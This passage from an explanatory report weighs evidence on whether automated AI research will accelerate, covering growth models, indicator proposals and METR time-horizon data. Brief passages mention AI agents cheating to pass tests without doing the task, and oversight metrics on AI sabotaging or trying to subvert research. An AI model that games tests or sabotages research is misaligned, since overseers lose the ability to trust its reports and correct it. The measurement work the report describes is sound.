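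AI may also speed up only some kinds of improvement. It is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as in rewriting the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If such a program already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains like this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until AI has used up the easy improvements. A company could pass a test for self-sustaining progress during a spurt and fail it a year later.

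METR saw something similar when it had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people also compete. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one task, and newer agents might get further. If the pattern holds more widely, companies will gain little from running many more copies of the same AI, but could still gain from better AI.

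The feedback could also improve some abilities and not others. AI needs only the skills of an algorithm designer to make training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in efficiency could accelerate without similar acceleration in the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, if those abilities depend on data that are hard to collect.

### The time each generation takes

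The growth equation treats software as improving continuously, with each gain helping the research immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model before it can use many of the gains, and training the most powerful models can take months.

Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay self-sustaining progress more than prevent it, because companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Total training time then never exceeds 20 months, however many runs follow. If each run takes 75% as long as the one before, the limit is 8 months. But a company can't use the same part of an efficiency gain both to shorten training and to make the next model more capable.

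*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens if runs cannot keep getting shorter. In the growth equation, any *r* above 1 leads to a *singularity*, where *S* becomes infinite at a finite date. In the case with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, this would happen after 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects *S* to literally become infinite. Researchers use the equation because it might describe a long period of growth before something else intervenes.

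Ord replaces the continuous equation with discrete steps, each of which is one trip around the feedback loop. He calls the length of a step the *generation time*. If generation times never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit before any given date. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. For example, times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, never add up to more than 2 years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

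He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, leading to a singularity after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 46.5 months, but from then on speed doubles once a month. The doublings stop getting quicker, but computers still become about 4,000 times as fast every year.

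The self-sustaining scenario can happen without a singularity. Even if generation time is fixed, the pace can keep rising if each generation brings a larger percentage improvement than the last. Ord's example is growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If each generation brings the same percentage improvement, the pace rises only while generations are getting shorter. Ord finds it plausible that AI research would start out self-sustaining, settle into the accelerated scenario once generations reach their minimum length, and level off as AI approaches some upper limit.

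Ord's conclusion depends on how short generations can become. He considers it highly unlikely that they could shrink to almost nothing. An AI system can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model does not change. Better training methods take months to yield gains, and new chipmaking technology takes decades. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful that AI could find ways to modify existing models without retraining them. Neither side has measured the minimum length of a generation, and a minimum of one day would have very different consequences from one of six months.

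### How strong is the loop now?

The condition that *r* exceeds 1 assumes that AI does all the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a more general condition for a company that has automated only part of its research. It uses a number similar to the reproduction number for a disease. This number is the amount by which a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If AI does all the research and none of the gain is lost in testing, training or deployment, the number equals λ/β.

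Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive but makes further progress 4% harder. If half of the potential gain reaches the next model, the result is 0.5 × 10 / 4, or 1.25. If slow human review lets only a third through, the result is 0.83. In the paper's simplest model, hiring more researchers would speed up progress in both cases but would not move either result across the threshold.

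The delay between an improvement and its effect on research limits how soon anyone would notice AI research speeding itself up. If the delay is six months and the result is 1.25, an extra gain can grow by at most 25% every six months. The result can also fall again as research gets harder. In one illustrative run, it rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human level, yet going from human level to far more capable AI takes 12 years instead of 72. The run uses assumed numbers rather than estimates, but it shows how a brief period above 1 could have lasting effects.

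Cunningham and colleagues put real data into a similar condition. They multiply *r* by how much AI capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many AI tests. Data from past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, those points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

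Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

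The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but it covers only the main phase of training. The estimates they cite for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. On the other hand, they point out that research effort rises by less than uplift because labour is only part of that effort. They cite an estimate that staff accounted for about a third of the cost of developing models. The table shows how the result changes if these two figures replace the original ones and everything else stays the same.

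| Assumptions | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain seen per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | Nearly 2 times |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | Already strong enough |
| Labour is a third of research | 15% | 3% | About 5 times |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% | About 2.5 times |

The fourfold figure is also a self-assessment, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent jump. If the last four points alone had doubled research effort, the current gain would be well over 15% per point. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop was still too weak, but the data are poor and a little new evidence could overturn that conclusion.

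The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, well above the factor of nearly 2 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. As the table shows, counting labour as a third of research is enough to produce a factor at the bottom of his range. Naam also thinks that tests of task length overstate what AI can do in real research, but he still expects very rapid progress. He acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

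Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. Type 1 is higher productivity for human researchers, types 2 to 4 give AI increasing autonomy while returns diminish, and type 5 is a runaway loop that requires accelerating returns. He doubts that type 5 will happen without a major conceptual breakthrough. But in the growth model, a runaway loop is possible even with diminishing returns. In the case where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, progress keeps speeding up even though ideas get harder to find at every step, because the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Naam would need to show that returns diminish too quickly to sustain the loop, which depends on the value of *r*.

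All these conditions leave out revenue. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computers, which produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first, so progress could keep speeding up even if software alone is not enough. This acceleration would be slower, because companies have to build data centres and buy chips, and it would not count as self-sustaining in the sense used here. Local opposition or a shortage of electricity could interrupt it.

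### What companies could measure

To estimate *r*, outsiders need to know how fast software efficiency and research effort are growing. Efficiency is hard to calculate because public estimates of the computing power used for training have been unreliable for models released since 2024. For research effort, Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth of staff, experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much a company spends on each. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. That spending may be rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

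Even if companies published these figures, the simple ratio of the two growth rates would be reliable only while growth was steady. If a company multiplied its research effort within a few months, software would not have had time to respond, so the ratio would fall even if *r* had not changed. The method therefore works worst during a sudden acceleration, when people would most want to use it.

To gauge the computing bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Such a survey would be cheap, but judging by the table of elasticities, the answers would probably be hard to use. Doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 39% if it is 0.8 and by 41% if it is 1. Managers could not guess accurately enough to tell these cases apart, even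 though adding labour alone can at most double research effort in the first and can raise it without limit in the last. Asking about ten times as much labour would separate the cases better, since research effort would be multiplied by 1.8, 2.7 and 3.2 respectively, but few managers have experienced anything like that increase.

An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly give some teams much more labour and others much more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones. AI labour would also make it practical to test tenfold or hundredfold increases, at which different elasticities would lead to clearly different results.

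Companies could also record how many AI-generated improvements end up in the next model and how long that takes. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. If generations stopped getting shorter while each brought the same percentage improvement, the pace would level off.

Measurements inside one company could miss part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold together even when none of them crosses it alone, because improvements at one company raise productivity at the others through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each company could then correctly report that its own loop was too weak to sustain acceleration while progress across the industry kept speeding up.

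Ord warns that all such measurements describe the loop at its current level, but whether progress will keep speeding up depends on how returns change at levels that nobody has reached. An *r* above 1 today is some evidence of self-sustaining progress, and an *r* below 1 is some evidence against it. He recommends also tracking how the measured returns change over time, and how far and how quickly generation times could fall.

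## What makes an observation tell the scenarios apart?

An observation helps a forecaster choose between two scenarios only if it is more likely in one than in the other. For example, news that a company has automated more of its work helps little, because it fits all four scenarios.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one scenario over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first scenario divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the two scenarios unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the first by ten.

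### A worked update

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster gives the stalled scenario a 20% chance, on-trend 40%, accelerated 30% and self-sustaining 10%. They then learn that AI capabilities improved twice as fast over the past year as before.

The forecaster estimates how probable a doubling of the pace was under each scenario. It would be very unlikely if research were stalling. It would also be unusual in the on-trend scenario, though progress varies from year to year. In the two faster scenarios, it would be about as likely as not, since the pace could also have risen by a different amount. The forecaster multiplies each scenario's starting probability by the matching estimate, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%.

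| Scenario | Before | Probability of the observation | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 2% |
| On-trend | 40% | 0.1 | 0.040 | 16% |
| Accelerated | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 | 59% |
| Self-sustaining | 10% | 0.6 | 0.060 | 24% |

The combined probability of the two slower scenarios falls from 60% to about 17%. A single year of data is almost enough to rule out a stall, because the data are 25 times as likely under accelerated progress as under stalled progress.

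The probability of the self-sustaining scenario more than doubles, from 10% to 24%, but only because the slower scenarios become less likely. The observation barely favours it over the accelerated scenario, a one-off rise in speed, with a likelihood ratio of just 1.2. Accelerated progress was three times as likely as self-sustaining progress before the observation, and is still two and a half times as likely afterwards.

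Another year of observation would help more. Suppose progress in that year runs at three times the old pace, and the forecaster puts the probability of this at 0.01, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.4 under the four scenarios, given what happened the year before. The probability of the self-sustaining scenario rises to 60%, and that of the accelerated one falls to 38%. The forecaster has learned much more about which of these two is happening, but had to wait another year.

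### Can new evidence settle the dispute?

The arithmetic is easy once people agree on the likelihoods, but they often disagree. Toner and colleagues report that participants in the Georgetown workshop had different mental models of how automation proceeds, and so read the same data differently. For example, AI systems at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer and predict rapid improvement once somebody fixed it.

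Both sides can also read evidence of success as support for their view. One side takes a growing share of automated tasks to mean that the remaining tasks will soon follow. The other replies that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so research is only approaching its next bottleneck faster. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

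According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They suggest that the field may resemble what Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers share no standard for what counts as evidence. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. They had invited 182 people, so those who took part may not be typical of either group.

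These findings show that people disagree now, but not that evidence cannot change their minds. Each excuse also implies a prediction, so if poor software explains why a model cannot use a mouse, the model should improve quickly when the software does. Suppose someone is 90% sure of fast progress, which is odds of 9 to 1. If two of their predictions fail, and each failure was three times as likely under slow progress, the odds fall to even. They can avoid this conclusion only by changing how likely they say each failure was under each scenario, which is much harder if they wrote those estimates down beforehand.

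The workshop's pessimism is therefore most justified for evidence about the share of work that AI does, and about individual weaknesses that could prove either temporary or permanent. It is less justified for the measured pace of progress, because several years at the old pace would be hard to reconcile with self-sustaining acceleration under any theory. But this evidence arrives slowly, and Toner and colleagues were asking what anyone could know in advance, when a bottleneck that has not yet slowed research looks the same as no bottleneck.

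Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose concrete triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a good reason to reconsider a forecast that advanced AI is decades away. But knowing that AI does more than half of AI research would do little to help us tell the four scenarios apart.

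### Which indicators have researchers proposed?

Anyone can watch for some signs without help from AI companies. If fast progress is coming, the methods that work in mathematics and programming should begin to work on tasks without clear right answers. AI agents should handle longer assignments, resist attempts to trick them and gain customers beyond early adopters. Spending on data centres should keep multiplying, and researchers should regularly find fundamentally new techniques.

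These signs are more useful for estimating when AI could replace most workers than how fast AI research is moving. Companies commit to data centres years ahead, so construction could continue well into a stall. Customers could also adopt agents slowly while research inside AI companies accelerated. A new technique would be evidence against a stall, but people might have discovered it without much help from AI.

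Toner and colleagues sort their list of indicators into three groups. The first measures broad ability, including long tasks, messy tasks and learning on the fly. The second covers AI research skills, in ascending order: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no tests for the last two skills, so they suggest timing how quickly AI progresses through the first two. The third group consists of signs inside companies, such as the share of computing power that goes to experiments AI designed. A rise in that share would suggest that managers had come to trust AI's research taste.

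They also mark which indicators seem especially valuable or easy to collect. They give both marks to measurements of research progress and to researchers' own impressions. They give neither to changes in the tasks that make up AI research, although new kinds of human work would be the clearest sign of the "expanding pie" trajectory. An indicator that ranks low in general can therefore still be the best one for a particular question.

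*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Ten are relevant to how much of the research AI does or how fast AI improves.

| Metric | What it would measure | Who holds the data, and what is public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skills | How well AI does tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | Companies and outside testers often publish results, mostly for software engineering |
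| Trials with people and AI | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams perform on the same tasks | A few organisations have run and published related studies |
| Computing efficiency | How much less computing power a given test score needs each year | Companies have the best data, and outsiders publish estimates |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up their work | Companies publish occasional results |
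| High-stakes decisions | AI's role in choices such as whether to start a large training run | Companies would first have to design the survey |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, experiments and checking AI's work | Companies would need tracking software |
| Research staff | Number, seniority and spread of performance | Companies have records, and outsiders can estimate numbers from sites such as LinkedIn |
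| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Companies track it closely, and outsiders make rough estimates from spending |
| Computing share of spending | Computing costs as a percentage of the research budget | Companies could calculate it from their accounts |
| AI permissions | Which actions AI may take without human approval | Companies set the rules but would have to compile them |

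The other four concern oversight. They cover how often a company's safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research, how readily models misbehave in tests, how many AI-produced results contain defects, and how often AI tries to subvert real research. They are mainly useful for judging safety, though a high defect rate would also mean that AI speeds up research less.

Of the 14 metrics, computing efficiency is the most directly connected to the four scenarios, because it tracks the pace of progress itself. But it has a serious weakness, because some improvements work better at larger scales. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which a newer model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computing power. A company that built bigger computers could therefore report faster efficiency gains even if its research had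 not sped up.

Most of the other metrics show only how much of the research AI does. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) distinguish data that would help estimate the likelihood of an explosion from data that would help detect its start. The likelihood depends on how tight the research bottlenecks are and how quickly returns to research diminish. To detect the start, observers would need to know how much of the research AI does and how fast efficiency is improving.

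Companies hold most of both kinds of data. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify which indicators to report, and that voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven. They propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the criticism of current reporting comes partly from inside the industry. Toner and colleagues warn that if strict legal duties were imposed, lawyers might restrict what companies now share with officials informally.

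### What spoils an indicator?

A test stops being useful when models approach the maximum score. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. Their scores would have levelled off whether research was stalling or accelerating, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. METR's set of timed tasks has also become too easy to measure the strongest models reliably.

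Training to the test has the opposite effect, because it can raise scores without improving real ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. Companies can also tune a model for one measure. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking differed substantially from the one it released. Testers can reduce these problems by keeping questions secret and replacing them often.

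Even a moderate chance of a faulty measure can greatly weaken the evidence. In the worked update, suppose the measure has a 30% chance of being broken, and that a broken measure would show a doubling half the time in every scenario. The likelihood ratio between accelerated and stalled progress then falls from 25 to about 3, and the two slower scenarios end up with a combined probability of 37% instead of 17%.

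Self-reports are easy to collect but can be badly wrong. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Self-reports can also understate AI's benefits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that researchers may stop counting the time AI saves on a task once they no longer think of the task as part of their job. Companies might also exaggerate automation to attract investors, or understate it to avoid government intervention.

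Indicators can also give too much weight to easy tasks. Testers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers because they are easier to set and mark. Suppose such tasks make up 90% of a test but only half of real research. An AI that could do all of them and nothing else would score 90% on the test but leave half of the research to people. Records of delegated work have a similar bias, since researchers tend to delegate what they expect AI to do well.

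If companies keep their best models internal, tests of public models could show on-trend progress even while AI progress is accelerating. Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use, four expected a public release and six thought it was more complicated. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competition and the shortage of computing power, while those who expected release pointed to the need for revenue. Regular disclosure of how far internal models are ahead of public ones would help outsiders correct for the difference.

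The most direct evidence may come too late to act on. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation that has already happened. The last increases in AI's share of research work may also look small, even if they allow much faster research. If AI did its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 45% to 50% would increase the maximum speed of research from 1.8 to 2 times the original. Raising it from 95% to 99% would increase the maximum from 20 to 100 times.

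Annual reports could miss most of a rapid acceleration in research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stayed at the levels estimated from past data and no other bottleneck appeared. A government that received one report a year might see only one in that time. Tests of research skills give earlier warning because AI gains an ability before companies use it widely, but it is hard to predict from test scores how much real research will change.

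Forecasters can reduce some of these problems by combining indicators that don't share the same flaw. Suppose three staff surveys each favour acceleration over on-trend progress by 3 to 1. If their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 27 to 1. If respondents in all three surveys overestimated AI's help in the same way, it might be little higher than 3 to 1. A staff survey would add more when combined with an outside estimate of computing efficiency than with another staff survey, because the survey and the estimate are less likely to share a mistake.

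## What does the length of tasks AI can complete show?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Many forecasts of automated AI research start from METR's measurements of time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's series the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The latest models have horizons of about a working week on METR's tests, but data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest much shorter horizons on real research.

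### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure because it was unclear what scores on AI tests meant for real work. The method has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR scores each attempt.
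3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The length at which the curve reaches 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it reaches 80%.

The curve has this form:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. If *k* were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 16 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall from four hours to one.

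The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in much less time. The result applies only to tasks like those in the test, so the model may not be able to do half of all 16-hour jobs.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, because that time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR's summary of the same title (2025) explains that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

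### From minutes to a working week

Most values in this table come from Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. The last value comes from a newer suite, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
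| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The estimates depend on the tasks and the statistical method. Before METR revised its task suite in January, it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The new suite raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

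By then the strongest models were succeeding on too many of the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable. METR published its next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse where the work required judgement.

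*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra, citing reporting by The Information. It also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Both numbers are second-hand and rounded, but they fit the earlier series. A horizon of 16 hours in March that doubled every four months would reach 45 hours in September.

### Why do the doubling times differ?

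People quote doubling times of seven months, four months and 89 days for the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly because they include different years. In January, METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Others had noticed the change earlier, though it looked smaller then. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time had fallen from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then if companies succeeded in scaling up reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 reached less than four hours.

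Estimates over short periods are unreliable because they depend on one or two models. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew at a rate that would double it about every six months. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time was about two months. AI research probably did not become three times as fast that winter.

The change in 2024 is less likely to be noise because the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast that year. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Companies had been spending little on it, so they could multiply that spending quickly without a similar increase in their total computing costs. They can no longer do this once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

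METR's November result, a doubling time of about 3.6 months, shows no such slowdown yet. Even if growth slowed later, the earlier gains would remain. Two years of doubling every three and a half months leaves time horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

### How far is it to automated research?

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16 hours measured for Claude Mythos Preview, so reaching it would take about seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach a working year 20 months after March 2026, in late 2027. Doubling every four months would take 28 months, until mid-2028, and doubling every seven months would take 49 months, until spring 2030.

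Forecasters also disagree on how long a horizon automated research requires. Jurkovic estimates a month and a half and Lifland ten years for a superhuman coder. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that a six-month horizon would probably be enough for AI companies to double the speed of their research, which is much less demanding than automating it. The next table shows how many months it would take to reach each length from a horizon of one 40-hour week.

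| Horizon required | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 2.6 | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| 6 months (1,000 hours) | 4.6 | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 26 | 36 | 63 |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, using Lifland's threshold instead of Jurkovic's adds 25 months. In the one-year row, using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest adds 23 months. Better measurements of the trend would therefore leave about half of the disagreement.

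The threshold could be low because people can divide long projects into short ones. If a year-long project consists of fifty separate pieces of about a week each, an agent with a reliable horizon of a few weeks could do every piece, as long as somebody plans the project and fits the pieces together. But test tasks come with clear instructions and depend little on other people's work, so a model might need a horizon of years on them before it could handle a few months of real work. That would make the threshold high.

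Neither argument helps if the missing skill has little to do with task length. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds that much of the November 2026 debate treats research taste as the main limiting factor. Choosing a good experiment may take a researcher ten minutes, so a model could have a time horizon of one year and still choose experiments badly.

### Could the horizon grow faster than exponentially?

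If task length grows exponentially, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, partly because each may require less new skill. Someone who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, whereas moving from an hour's work to a week's means learning to plan, keep track of progress and recover from mistakes.

Equal improvements in an agent's ability to fix its own errors could produce larger and larger jumps in its horizon, the length of tasks it can complete. Suppose an agent makes errors at a steady rate and any error it fails to fix ruins the task. Compared with an agent that fixes no errors, one that fixes 25% of them has a horizon 1.33 times as long. Fixing 50% makes the horizon twice as long, and fixing 75% makes it four times as long. If the agent could fix every error, its horizon would have no limit.

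Doubling times could also shorten because of the feedback loop, if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But the horizon could grow faster than exponentially even if research continued at the same pace, if later doublings are easier. Forecasters who saw doubling times shorten would need other evidence to identify the cause.

Small reductions in the time each doubling takes add up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take about 21 months instead of 28. The total would stay under 40 months however many doublings followed.

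The published figures don't show this pattern so far. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November is longer than the 89 days that METR estimated in January. The comparison is rough because the task suite changed, but a single speedup around 2024 fits the data at least as well as continuous acceleration.

### How precise are the measurements?

METR has few long tasks, though its January revision increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Suppose a model succeeds on half of 31 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. The standard error from chance alone would be about 9 percentage points. If *k* is 1, a true success rate one standard error lower, at 41%, would mean a horizon of 11 hours, and one standard error higher, at 59%, would mean 23 hours.

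The human times are uncertain too. A skilled programmer who has never seen a piece of software takes longer to change it than someone who works on it every day, perhaps up to ten times as long. If METR's times were too long by the same factor for every task, its horizons would be too long but its doubling times would be correct. If the factor grew with task length, METR would also overestimate the growth. For example, if someone who knows the software would need half an hour for a "one-hour" task and four hours for a "16-hour" task, an AI that progressed from the first to the second would have doubled its horizon three times rather than four.

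Another problem is that agents sometimes cheat by passing a test without doing the task. In January, METR changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. In its June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still got three different horizons depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider the results robust.

Even when an AI passes a test without cheating, its work may not be useful. METR's *Notes* describe a study of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed those tests.

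The apparent growth rate also depends on whether the time horizon is measured at a 50% or 80% success rate. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter said that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier rate of growth after OpenAI's o3 model, while the 50% horizon kept growing quickly. Others replied that noise might have inflated the recent 50% values, and that some METR staff also suspected this.

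Which of the two matters more depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes ten minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and the researcher redoes the failures, the researcher spends an average of 2 hours 10 minutes per task, so delegation saves almost half the time. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to four hours and delegation saves no time. With the same two-hour check but an 80% success rate, the average is 2 hours 48 minutes.

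METR tests only publicly available models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also skips some releases or measures them late because its staff time is limited. The time-horizon series can therefore lag behind the models that companies use for their own research.

### What happens on real work inside AI companies?

OpenAI reported in November 2026 how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. METR times people on its tasks, but OpenAI uses estimates of how much human work each task would need.

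| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's. But the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16, because success rates rose most, in relative terms, on the longest tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% values are much less reliable, since they lie far outside the range of the data and change by several minutes if the percentages are rounded differently.

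Changes in the tasks researchers delegate could also distort both results. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement. Success rates would rise even with the same model if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, but would understate progress if researchers delegated harder tasks as the models improved.

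The agents' success also depends on the type of task, not just its length. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Across broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A company whose agents have an average horizon of two hours may therefore still need people for ten-minute tasks of a type the agents do poorly.

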